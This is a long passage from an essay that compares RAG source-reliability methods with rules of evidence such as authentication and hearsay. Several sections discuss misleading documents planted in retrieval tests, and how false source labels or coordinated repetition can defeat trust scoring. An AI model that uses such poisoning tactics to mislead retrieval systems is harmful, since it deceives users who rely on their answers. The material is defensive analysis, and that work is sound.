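Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.90 to the question and a government page has 0.70. The blog post ranks first on similarity alone. If the system multiplies similarity by a prior of 0.5 for blogs and 0.9 for government pages, the blog post scores 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the government page ranks first with 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63. Since similarity cannot exceed 1, no blog post can score above 0.50, so a government page with a similarity above 0.56 outranks every blog post.

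The priors in the experiment are the researchers' own assumptions about health information. The last column below shows where the magnesium pages might fit.

| Source type | Prior | Magnesium page |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 | Review of randomized trials |
| Government | 0.90 | |
| Established news | 0.75 | Newspaper story |
| Organization report | 0.70 | Manufacturer's summary, perhaps |
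| Blog | 0.50 | |
| User-generated | 0.40 | Forum post |
| Unknown | 0.35 | Article with no author or date |
| AI-generated | 0.30 | |

The shop has no obvious place in this scheme, and the manufacturer scores fairly well. The bottom two rows also create a bad incentive, because an AI-generated page scores higher if it is not labeled as AI-generated.

The researchers tested the formula on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to be medically misleading and similar to the test questions. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, reranked them and kept five. Precision in the top five, the share of those documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents to 3.6.

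"Relevant" here means on topic, so the result does not show that the answers became more accurate. It is odd that a source prior helps find on-topic documents, since a forum post can be on topic too. Perhaps the documents marked as relevant came mostly from the types with high priors. One optional part of the system rewards source types that match the "expected relevant types", which suggests that the researchers expected a link between source type and relevance.

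The prior did little to demote the misleading documents, which are a better test. Their share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The effect was this small even though every misleading document was labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated" and so had one of the lowest priors. On the open web, a publisher can choose a better label. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that misleading documents with false labels were harder to keep low in the ranking. They used only ten questions, did not test for statistical significance, and call their results exploratory.

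### Reliability from disagreement

A system can also estimate reliability from the documents themselves. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this by comparing sources on a set of test questions, without needing to know the right answers. Their method, RA-RAG, works as follows:

1. A language model answers each question several times, using documents from one source each time. If the source has nothing relevant, it should answer "I don't know".
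2. The sources vote on each question. At first, all votes count equally.
3. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out the times it did not know.
4. With *N* sources, a source's new weight is *N* × reliability − 1. The vote and the weights are then recalculated until they settle.

In one example, a system asks six sources when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* begins. Three give no date. Two, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, give November 2018, and one, with 0.89, gives the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote would choose 2018. The formula chooses 2017 because it gives the correct source a weight of 4.34 and the two wrong sources weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together.

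The method is weak because its first vote counts every source equally. Suppose three shops give the same wrong answer to every test question and a medical review gives the right one. The shops win every vote and get a reliability of 1, while the review gets 0. The formula then gives each shop a weight of 3 and the review a weight of −1, so the review's support counts against an answer.

Tests of RA-RAG used nine simulated sources, some right 90 percent of the time and the others only 10 percent. When more than four sources were unreliable, simple voting failed badly and RA-RAG did much better, probably because the unreliable sources did not all make the same mistakes. Shops that copy from one another would be harder to handle because they can repeat the same errors.

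Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on three real sources, using the top 20 results from Google News to check each claim.

| Source | Claims | Share true | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 |
| A breaking-news account on X | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 |

The estimates are close, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may well have included fact-checks of the same claims. Hwang and colleagues say the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, where there are few other sources to compare. The scores also need regular updating, since a hacked account keeps its good score until the next update.

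### Trust passed between agreeing documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a few documents that users have marked as reliable or unreliable, and spread those judgments to the rest. Their system, TrustPropRAG, links documents that support each other, contradict each other or come from the same source. Each document *i* then gets a trust score *τ<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, chosen to make the following penalties as small as possible in total:

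- (*τ<sub>i</sub>* − *τ<sub>j</sub>*)² if documents *i* and *j* support each other or share a source
- (*τ<sub>i</sub>* + *τ<sub>j</sub>* − 1)² if they contradict each other
- (*τ<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>i</sub>*)² if users have rated document *i*, where *y<sub>i</sub>* is close to 1 for a reliable document and close to 0 for an unreliable one

If users mark a medical review as reliable, a newspaper story that agrees with it gains trust. A shop's page that contradicts the review loses trust, as does any source that agrees with that page.

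The user ratings are essential because the support and contradiction links sort documents into camps but contain no information on which camp is right. Replacing every score *τ* with 1 − *τ* would make the most trusted documents the least trusted, but would not change the penalties for support and contradiction.

For each question, the system ranks documents by 0.6 × trust + 0.4 × similarity. Because this formula adds trust and similarity, a document with no trust can still score up to 0.4 if it closely matches the question. The source-prior formula multiplies them, so the same document would score 0.

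In tests on three question sets, 38 to 57 percent of the top five documents were accurate under ordinary retrieval, compared with 77 to 96 percent under TrustPropRAG. TrustPropRAG's share of correct answers was 3 to 11 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

The test conditions somewhat favored the system. The researchers wrote the false documents themselves and simulated the user ratings, which covered 30 percent of the documents. In two of the three datasets they also invented the sources and made each one either always accurate or always false, so a single rating was strong evidence about every other document from that source. Removing the links between documents from the same source lowered the accurate share in one comparison from 92 to 79 percent, still well above the 62 percent from using the ratings without spreading them to other documents.

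Li and Chen ran an experiment that bears on Barzun's rules of weight. On one dataset, they put the trust scores in the prompt and told the model to rely more on documents with higher scores, without changing which documents it saw. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 percent, so a model can follow a rule of weight to some extent. Reranking the documents by trust, without showing the scores, raised the figure to 41 percent, and doing both raised it to 46 percent.

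### MIRAGE's claim graph and gate

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges the retrieved documents as a group and may reject them all. The system treats each sentence in the top 20 passages as a claim. When two claims from different passages share many words, a small language model classifies whether one supports or contradicts the other. The system also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims. The results form a graph in which points are claims and lines show support or contradiction between them.

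Each claim then gets a score:

score = log(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × domain trust + 0.3 × similarity

The first supporting claim adds log 2, or about 0.69, to a source's score. Moving from the least trusted kind of domain (0.20) to the most trusted (0.90) adds only 0.35, so reputation can never outweigh the first supporting claim. This limit is useful because the domain scores are crude. For example, Wikipedia gets 0.90, while *Encyclopaedia Britannica* gets 0.50 because its address ends in ".com".

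The system next removes claims that score badly or contradict the others. The remaining claims pass through a gate only if they come from at least two domains and no more than 98 percent of the links between them are contradictions. The limit on contradictions is so loose that it must rarely matter. The two-domain requirement, which resembles the old rule that a conviction needs two witnesses, accounts for most rejections when all the passages are false.

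If the gate opens, the model answers from the surviving claims. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite accurate passages to include at least one error each. The table below shows GPT-4o-mini's factuality scores out of 100, with how often the gate opened in the last column.

| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Gate opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
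| Half falsified | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All falsified | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

These are large improvements. When the gate stays shut, the system tells the model to answer from memory and to be open about its uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini scores 75.9 on these questions with no documents, so most of the gain in the bottom row comes from ignoring the false passages. This works for questions whose answers the model already knows, but it may not help with last night's news.

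A court that excluded all the plaintiff's evidence would rule against the plaintiff rather than ask the jurors to decide the case from what they had heard before the trial. The equivalent for MIRAGE would be to abstain when its gate admits no sources.

The falsified passages were also easier to catch than a coordinated campaign would be, because the researchers falsified each one separately and the errors would seldom have matched. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the system may treat a falsehood as trustworthy when several sources repeat it.

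### ERAG and conflicting evidence

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) scores the disagreement between documents and uses that score to decide whether the system answers. In the system, called ERAG, a small language model reads each passage and gives points to each candidate answer the passage supports. With *M* candidate answers, the passage's belief score for an answer is that answer's points divided by (total points + *M*), and the passage's uncertainty is *M* divided by the same sum.

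Take two candidate answers, that magnesium relieves cramps and that it does not. The shop's page gets 8 points for "relieves" and none for the other, so its belief is 8/10 = 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. An irrelevant page gets no points, and its uncertainty is 1. Now suppose the medical review gives 8 points to "does not relieve". To combine the two pages, the system multiplies their numbers:

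- Conflict: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Support for each answer: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16
- Shared uncertainty: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The traditional way to combine such numbers, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The uncertainty becomes 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11, which is lower than for either page alone, even though the pages contradict each other. ERAG instead moves 60 percent of the conflict into uncertainty, which becomes 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42.

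The system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35. From 0.35 up to 0.65, it explains that the sources disagree and describes both sides. At 0.65 or above, it abstains. In this case it would report the disagreement, which seems right. If both pages had supported the same answer, the uncertainty would have been 0.04 and the system would have answered directly.

The system adds pages one at a time, so when there are more than two, their order can change the result. Suppose a second shop agrees with the first. If the system combines the two shops and then adds the review, the uncertainty is 0.47 and it reports a disagreement. If it combines one shop with the review and then adds the other shop, the same evidence gives an uncertainty of 0.22, and the system answers that magnesium works without reporting a disagreement.

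Hossain and colleagues tested ERAG on questions with ambiguous or contradictory documents. The share of answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim was 68.4 percent for ordinary RAG, 45.3 percent for Corrective RAG and 34.8 percent for ERAG. ERAG also abstained more often than Corrective RAG, in 39.2 percent of cases compared with 25.1 percent. On a separate set of questions without conflicts, it abstained less often than Corrective RAG and was almost as accurate. ERAG's error rate rose to 45.6 percent when the researchers replaced its own rule with Dempster's, so its treatment of conflict seems to be what reduces errors.

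The system treats all sources as equally reliable, so the shop counts as much as the review. Hossain and colleagues suggest adding source credibility in future work. *ERA* (2026), a different method with a similar name, uses the same theory of evidence to measure conflict between the documents and what the model learned in training.

### Ranking compared with a threshold

Ranking is relative, so the best source in a bad set still comes first. Suppose a search finds only the forum post, with a similarity of 0.9, and the anonymous article, with 0.8. Under the source-prior formula, they score 0.36 and 0.28, so the forum post ranks first. Halving every prior would lower the scores to 0.18 and 0.14 but leave the order unchanged. For given similarities, the order depends only on the priors' relative sizes, so a set of very low priors can give the same ranking as a set of very high ones.

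Admissibility is a threshold, so it is possible that nothing passes. If all of a party's evidence is inadmissible, the judge does not admit the least bad piece just to give the jury something to consider.

In the reranking experiment, the ten misleading documents all had priors of 0.30 or 0.40. Excluding every document with a prior below 0.45 would have reduced their share of the top five from 0.32 to zero, whereas using the same priors for ranking reduced it only to 0.28. Although the exclusion rule would also have removed every honest forum post and would fail against false labels just as ranking does, it would have made far better use of the information the system had.

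The methods differ in what they do when every retrieved source is bad:

| Method | What happens |
|---|---|
| PageRank, source priors | The least bad documents go to the model |
| RA-RAG | The most reliable sources with something relevant, up to four, still vote |
| TrustPropRAG | The top five documents go to the model, with their trust scores |
| MIRAGE | If the gate stays shut, the model answers from memory |
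| ERAG | It abstains if the documents are uninformative enough, but answers directly if they agree |

Using a ranking score as a threshold takes care, because multiplying similarity by the prior combines two questions that courts treat separately, whether evidence is relevant and whether some rule excludes it. A government page with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.45, the same as the blog post in the earlier example, although the government page is reliable but only partly fits the question, while the blog post fits well but is doubtful. A threshold on the prior alone would separate them.

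A threshold also needs more accurate scores than a ranking does. A ranking works if the scores place government pages above blogs by about the right proportion, but choosing a threshold of 0.7 requires knowing what 0.7 means. RA-RAG's estimates can be read as the share of a source's answers that are correct, at least when the vote usually finds the right answer. The priors in the reranking experiment cannot be read this way because nobody measured them.

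### Source reputation and character evidence

Most of these scores judge a document partly by the reputation or past record of its source. Courts are wary of that kind of reasoning. Under Rule 404, a party generally cannot use evidence of a person's character to show that the person acted in keeping with it on a particular occasion. In the shooting case, the plaintiff could not use the fights his roommate had started in the past to argue that the roommate was violent and so probably fired the gun, but he could use them for another purpose, such as showing a motive. The Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948) that character is relevant but juries tend to give it too much weight.

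A web page resembles a witness more than a defendant, and the rules on character evidence are looser for witnesses. Rule 608 lets a party attack a witness's credibility with testimony about the witness's reputation for truthfulness, or with someone's opinion of it. The testimony must concern truthfulness, so a score like PageRank, which measures how much attention a page attracts, would be irrelevant. A party may present evidence of a witness's truthful character only after someone has attacked it.

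A retrieval system could copy this last restriction by checking reputation only when documents disagree. But if the system found only the shop's page, nothing would contradict it, and the system would never check its reputation. The restriction makes sense in court because an opponent is there to make the attack.

Rule 608 also bars outside evidence of particular lies the witness has told, apart from criminal convictions, though the judge may let a lawyer ask the witness about them. Without this limit, a trial could turn into a series of smaller trials about old lies. Retrieval systems should instead favor specifics, because a record of 388 checked claims, as for Politician A, is much better evidence than a general reputation, and software can compile such records without delaying a trial. Fairness to the accused, another reason to limit character evidence, matters less when the question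 is whether to rely on a web page.

The worry about excessive weight still applies, because a site's good reputation may not extend to the page in question. A newspaper that is reliable on politics may be careless about supplements, or may not have written the page at all. Some trusted websites publish material from outside companies that want to benefit from the site's ranking. If a shop placed its magnesium article in a newspaper this way, a system that scores whole domains would give the article the newspaper's score.

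Google has had a policy against this practice since 2024. It can take a "manual action" against the part of a site that hosts such material, which affects how only that part appears in search results. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) changed the policy's effect in the European Economic Area after discussions with the European Commission. Manual actions have had no effect on searches there since August 30, but Google may separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks on its own. The shop's article would then have to earn its own reputation, but only if Google had noticed that the shop was behind it.

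## Establishing where a document comes from

A reliability score helps only if the system attaches it to the right source. If a newspaper hosts an article that a shop wrote, the newspaper's score is misleading. Courts handle this problem through authentication, in which the party offering an item shows that it is what the party claims, though an authentic document can still contain errors and lies.

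### Authentication in court

Rule 901(a) (United States Code, *Article IX. Authentication and Identification*, 2011) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims. As under Rule 104(b), the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) starts from the same test for emails, websites and social media posts.

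How hard it is to authenticate a document depends on what the party claims it is. According to Johnson (2025) in *What Authentication Requires*, the first question a lawyer faces is which facts Rule 901 requires the party to support. A printout of a shop's web page is easy to authenticate as a page from the shop's website, but much harder to authenticate as advice from the shop's pharmacist.

A party can show where an item comes from through testimony from someone who knows it, or through distinctive details in the item itself. Favro's *Satisfying ESI Evidence Rules and Admissibility Standards* describes *United States v. Allen*, a drug and gun case in which prosecutors offered screenshots of a Facebook account. The profile photo looked like the defendant, the birthday was his, and the messages mentioned his phone number and his nickname as a dealer, "Ghost". The appeals court accepted these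 details as authentication. In *Hossfeld v. Allstate* (2024), however, a court refused to consider a company's spreadsheet, partly because the company had not authenticated it.

Rule 902 lists items that need no outside proof, such as newspapers, official publications and sealed public documents, because forgeries of them are rare. The other side may still argue that they are fake. Since 2017 the list has included two kinds of electronic record, for which a qualified person's certificate can replace live testimony:

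- Rule 902(13) covers records that a computer process generates, such as a server log. The certificate must show that the process produces an accurate result. According to Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, the rule combines an older test for such processes with the certification procedure for business records.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. As JD Supra explains, the copy must have the same hash as the original. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one comma in the file changes the string.

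Neither certificate shows that the contents are right. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, notes that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. A certified copy of the manufacturer's study would match the original file exactly, including any errors.

For physical evidence, courts also look at the chain of custody, a record of who held the item and when, from its collection to the trial. It matters most for items that look alike, such as bags of white powder. A gap in the record usually lowers the evidence's weight without making it inadmissible.

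### What a retrieval system could check

A secure (HTTPS) connection is good evidence of which domain sent a page. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a particular file there. The web server then uses a secret key to prove that the certificate belongs to it. On a platform where anyone can publish, however, readers can learn little about the author from the domain.

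Bylines and dates are easy to fake, since the publisher writes both. Many publishers repeat them in a machine-readable block called JSON-LD, which readers never see. Current systems seem to discard this block. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a study of AI search agents, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put codes into JSON-LD blocks on test pages. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never returned the codes. About 40 percent of the popular homepages the researchers checked use JSON-LD.

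An archive such as the Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Because the archive is independent of the publisher, its copy is better evidence of when a text appeared than the publisher's own date. But it rarely or never captures obscure pages.

A system can also hash any page it reads and check later whether the page has changed. It should hash the extracted text, because advertisements can change the underlying code at every visit. Matching hashes show only that two copies are the same, so the system needs a trustworthy record of when the first hash was calculated.

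The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard that combines several of these checks. Under the standard, a camera or editing program saves a file with a record of details such as the device, the time and any edits, along with a hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching certificate to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since. Another program can add a signed record that refers to the earlier one, producing something like a chain of custody. However, a signature does not make the statements in the record true, and anyone can remove the record from the file.

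| Check | Nearest legal counterpart | Presence on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Domain control | Newspapers and official publications (Rule 902) | Nearly universal |
| Author and date | Distinctive details (Rule 901) | Common in news and journals, patchy elsewhere |
| Archived copy | Certified business records (Rule 902) | Good for popular pages, poor for obscure ones |
| Content hash | Certified copies (Rule 902(14)) | Any system can calculate one, but few publishers post them |
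| C2PA record | Chain of custody | Some images and video, seldom ordinary articles |

Since so few articles have a C2PA record, the lack of one is almost no evidence against a page.

### Genuine, unchanged and true

These checks can help establish whether the named publisher issued a document and whether it has changed since. They don't establish whether the document is true, as some invented examples show.

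| Document | Did the named publisher issue it? | Has it changed since? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's page, which promises an end to cramps in one night | Yes | No | No |
| A pirated copy of the medical review with one result altered | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A forged health ministry leaflet that gives the correct maximum dose | No | No | Yes |

The shop's page would pass every provenance check, but that would not show that magnesium works, even if the shop named the author, signed the page and left identical copies in an archive for years. The checks do let the system attribute the claim correctly and apply whatever it knows about shops. However, a model may wrongly treat a "verified" label as a sign that the page is right. Designers could test for this by giving the model the same page with and without the label and comparing the implied likelihood ratios.

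An anonymous leak can be true and still fail nearly all the checks. Suppose someone uploads the manufacturer's internal report on an unpublished trial in which magnesium did no better than a placebo. The report is real, but it has no named author, it is hosted on a file-sharing site, and the uploader has removed the metadata. The manufacturer's favorable summary of its other study passes because it appears on the company's own website. A filter that required good provenance would therefore admit the misleading summary and exclude the informative report.

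Courts are more flexible about proof of origin. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes *State v. Amyda*, decided by the Iowa Supreme Court in October 2026. A woman had received a video of a man sexually abusing her while she slept. Police could not find the recording device or establish the video's digital history, but she recognized her bedroom, her clothing and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. The court held that her testimony was enough to authenticate the video.

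A retrieval system could likewise compare details in the leaked report with other records. It would have to be more careful than the Iowa court, because the woman knew the room firsthand, while the system has only other documents, which a forger could also have read. The best details are therefore ones that were not yet public when the document appeared. If an archive captured the leak in March, and the manufacturer filed the same table of results with a regulator in June, the leak is very probably genuine. Missing provenance is a good reason to look for such evidence before deciding whether to exclude a document.

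### Deepfakes and the base rate of trust

Authentication by distinctive details works best when forgery is difficult. In an essay on what happens when forgery becomes easy, the law professor Edward Cheng argues that people judge authenticity from a base rate, which is roughly how often items of that kind are genuine. The essay appears in *In Tribute* (Kendrick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2026), a collection in memory of Frederick Schauer.

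The base rate of forgery can matter more than anything visible in the document. Suppose a document has a flaw that is twice as common in forgeries as in genuine documents. If 99 percent of similar documents are genuine, this one is still 98 percent likely to be genuine. If only half are, it is 33 percent likely to be genuine.

Base rates of forgery change with technology. Printed letterhead was harder to forge than a handwritten note until cheap color printing made it easier. Courts traditionally treated a photograph as an illustration of a witness's testimony. When surveillance cameras began recording events that nobody had witnessed, courts started to admit images on proof that the recording process was reliable. Cheng expects that if convincing fakes become cheap and undetectable, trust will again depend on the person who vouches for the image. Cheng thinks the existing rules can handle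 this, but worries that members of distrusted groups will find it harder to be believed. Text has always been easy to fake, so a retrieval system already has to rely more on sources and independent records than on how a page reads.

People are also bad at telling authentic material from fakes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training did not help. They too often accepted fake images and audio and dismissed genuine video and text. A model might do better or worse, but these results are a reason not to treat human judgments of authenticity as correct labels when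 training a filter.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a two-step Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. The party who alleges a fake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item. The party offering the item must then show that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognizes it will ordinarily not be enough, because a good fake could fool the witness too. Wang and colleagues would require the challenger to show only a "specific, articulable basis" for suspicion.

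The committee has not adopted the draft, partly because courts have seen few such disputes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had faced one. The true number may be higher, since judges cannot report fakes that nobody noticed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving the wider project of AI rules.

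The committee would require evidence at the first step so that the court and the other party do not have to spend time and money disproving a bare claim of fakery. As more people learn about deepfakes, it becomes easier to claim that genuine evidence is fake, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". In its guidance, the Canadian Judicial Council treats this as a separate risk from fakery itself (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *Amyda*, the defense pointed to deepfakes in general but had no evidence that anyone had altered the video, and the court rejected the argument.

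A retrieval system could use the same two steps, accepting a document's apparent origin until there is specific evidence against it. A press release from the manufacturer that merely calls the leaked report a forgery would not be enough. Since a retrieval system has no opposing party to challenge a document's origin, software would have to do so, for instance when a page's text differs from the archived copy or its stated publisher does not control the domain.

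### Which version the system read

A retrieval system also handles evidence, so its chain of custody matters. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how AI search services store and reuse web pages. They put several unguessable codes on each test page and asked a service for one, which made it fetch the page. Later, they used another account to ask for a different code. If the service answered correctly and their server had received no new request, the service had used a stored copy.

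In every completed trial of their APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages fetched for one account when responding to another. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI could keep serving the old version for about 30 minutes, and Anthropic and xAI for a day or more. None of the three checked with the server whether a stored page had changed before reusing it. Publishers' instructions about how long to keep copies made little difference, though in mid-October Anthropic began to obey one that forbids storage, at least for the test pages.

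Tests on real websites gave similar results. For public pages that show a constantly changing number, OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven, while Google's were almost always current. When asked about roughly 90 frequently changing homepages, Anthropic's service used a copy more than a week old for 7 percent of its answers.

If a journal retracts the magnesium review one morning, an assistant may keep citing it as sound until the next day. A reader who follows the citation will find the retraction notice but can't tell whether the model had received it. Anthropic's interface reports when it fetched each page and what text it retrieved. The other three services reported no fetch time in these tests.

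A log of fetches would not be enough, because about 60 percent of the follow-up answers from OpenAI's service were still out of date after it had fetched an updated page. Services also read less than the server sends. None of the three services read text that appears only when a script runs, and xAI's service ignored everything after the first half megabyte.

The record should describe the text that enters the prompt, including its address, fetch time and hash. Keeping the full text would make the record more useful, but some publishers forbid storage. A hash is a reasonable compromise because it can later confirm that an archived copy matches the prompt text, even if the system didn't keep that text.

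### Which documents affected the answer

Even a perfect record of what the model read does not show what it used. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, separate the documents a system retrieves, the ones it cites and the ones that influence its answer. To measure influence, they remove one document at a time, have the model answer again and calculate

influence = 0.8 × change in wording + 0.2 × change in citations

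Each change is scored from 0 to 1. The change in wording is the share of all the words in the two answers that appear in only one of them.

In one reported example, a model received ten documents and was asked whether the filmmakers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly that both were American and cited the right two documents. However, one of the cited documents had little measured influence, while seven uncited documents had a lot.

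The result is weaker than it sounds. The average influence score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited document with "little" influence must have scored at least 0.65. It counted as low only because the system normally sets its cut-off at the median score for the question, so about half the documents always count as influential. The formula also counts rewording as influence, even if the conclusion stays the same. Faizan and Alharthi would prefer to compare the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, but their software did not provide these probabilities.

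They also ran the system on 7,405 questions without measuring influence, which would have required about eleven times as many model runs. Its citations scored 72 percent on average against the expected sources, but only 54 percent of its answers were correct. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so stronger models may behave differently.

Removing one document at a time also fails when documents overlap. If the medical review and the newspaper story both report that magnesium does not work, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither seems to matter. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) instead looks for a minimal piece of text from which the model gives the same answer. This could identify the review and the story separately. But if the model can give the same answer unaided, an irrelevant passage might also pass the test. Asking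 the question once with no documents would check for this.

Uncited documents can clearly affect an answer because the model reads everything in its prompt, although the *ProvenAI* example is weak evidence of this. Telling the model not to cite the forum post would therefore not exclude the post in the legal sense. To exclude it, the system has to remove the post before it reaches the model, much as Rule 103(d) tries to keep inadmissible evidence from reaching the jury.

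## Claims repeated from one source to another

A system may identify who published a page without identifying where the page's claims came from. The newspaper story about magnesium repeats claims from a medical review, which summarizes trials that the reporter may never have read. Courts apply the rule against hearsay to second-hand statements.

### Why courts exclude hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless a federal statute or another rule provides otherwise.

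Suppose that, in the shooting case, a neighbor told a police officer that the roommate "had a gun". If the officer repeats this in court, the jury has no way to find out about four possible problems:

- Perception: the neighbor may have seen the roommate from a distance, in bad light.
- Memory: she may have confused that day with another.
- Sincerity: she may have been lying.
- Ambiguity: she may have meant that he owned a gun, and the officer took her to mean that he was holding one.

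If the neighbor testified, the roommate's lawyer could ask her about each of these. The officer can't answer such questions because he knows only what she told him. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2020) gives this lack of cross-examination as the reason for the rule. The federal committee's note, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), lists perception, memory and narration, the last of which covers ambiguity.

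The same words are not hearsay if their truth doesn't matter. If the dispute were about whether the police had a reason to search the apartment, the officer could repeat what the neighbor said, because what would matter is that she said it. A system can likewise cite the shop's page for what the shop claims without a hearsay problem.

### Exceptions that resemble web sources

The federal rules contain dozens of exceptions, mostly for kinds of statement that courts consider unusually trustworthy. Several cover material that retrieval systems often find.

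The exception for public records is the broadest of these. According to Justia's *Rule 803*, it covers a public office's account of its own activities and matters that officials observed under a legal duty to report. In civil cases it also covers factual findings from an authorized investigation, such as a drug regulator's inquiry into a contaminated supplement. The record is admissible unless the opponent shows that its source or the circumstances make it untrustworthy.

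Another exception covers market prices, directories and similar lists on which the public or an occupation generally relies. According to vLex's *§ 33.15 Market Reports; Commercial Lists*, courts trust these partly because the compiler wants people to rely on them and so has a motive to be accurate. This reasoning applies well to a stock exchange's price page but not to a shop's list of the ten best magnesium tablets, because the shop earns money from selling the tablets whether or not the list is accurate.

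The medical review would fall under the exception for learned treatises, which includes articles in periodicals. An expert witness must rely on the article or be questioned about it in cross-examination, and an expert or the judge must establish that the publication is a reliable authority. A lawyer may then read the passage to the jury, but the jurors do not receive the article as an exhibit. Jurors could therefore hear the review, the best of the six magnesium pages, only with an expert present to explain it, and a retrieval system has no such expert.

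*Rule 803* also exempts authentic documents prepared before January 1, 1998. The web was small then, so this would help with very few pages.

*Rule 807*, the residual exception, covers statements that fit no other category. The judge must find "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness" and, since 2019, must consider any corroborating evidence. The party offering the statement must notify the other side, and the statement must be better evidence on its point than anything else that party can get with reasonable effort. This last requirement is close to Bentham's view that courts should hear second-hand evidence only when they cannot easily question the original speaker.

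Finally, Rule 805 admits hearsay within hearsay only if each statement qualifies for an exception (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2021). If a police report quotes the neighbor, the court has two statements to consider, the officer's and hers. The public-records exception might cover what the officer saw, but not what the neighbor said, because she had no duty to report.

### Canada's test

Canadian courts have similar exceptions and a general test for statements that fit none of them. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Khelawon* (2006). A cook at a retirement home found a resident badly injured in his room. He told her that the manager, Ramnarine Khelawon, had beaten him and threatened to kill him. A doctor found three broken ribs, which could have come from a beating or a fall. The cook then took the resident to the police, who videotaped his account. The resident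 died before the trial, so the defense could never question him.

Under the Canadian test, hearsay is inadmissible unless it is both necessary and reliable enough. The resident's death made the video necessary. The party offering the statement can usually show reliability in one of two ways:

- The circumstances in which someone made the statement leave no real concern about whether it is true.
- The factfinder can test the statement well enough by some means other than cross-examination.

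In the first case the judge must look at evidence for and against the statement's truth, but in the second the judge doesn't have to, because the factfinder will be able to do so.

The video failed on both counts. The resident's medical records described him as paranoid, he may not have understood the consequences of his statement, and the cook, whom Khelawon had fired, may have influenced him. Nobody could now question him about this. The trial judge had admitted the video largely because other residents had made strikingly similar accusations. The Supreme Court agreed that similarity can sometimes be enough, and pointed to an earlier case in which the accused had independently given an account that matched the complainant's. But the other residents' statements were even more doubtful than the video, so they could not support it. The court upheld Khelawon's acquittal.

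The Supreme Court of Canada (2022) later emphasized that a need for hearsay, however great, never makes up for a lack of reliability. On this view, a system shouldn't use the forum post merely because it found nothing better.

Canada has also kept its traditional hearsay exceptions. York University's *From Khan to Khelawon* (2007) explains that an earlier decision defended them as predictable and efficient. A designer has the same reasons to exempt some types of source in advance, such as official price lists, and examine only the rest individually.

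### What a literal rule would exclude

All six magnesium pages contain statements made outside the conversation between the user and the system, and the system would repeat them as true. A literal hearsay rule would exclude five of the pages and admit the review only with an expert. The results would be similar for most other questions, because the rule has no specific exception for news stories, encyclopedias, manuals or blogs.

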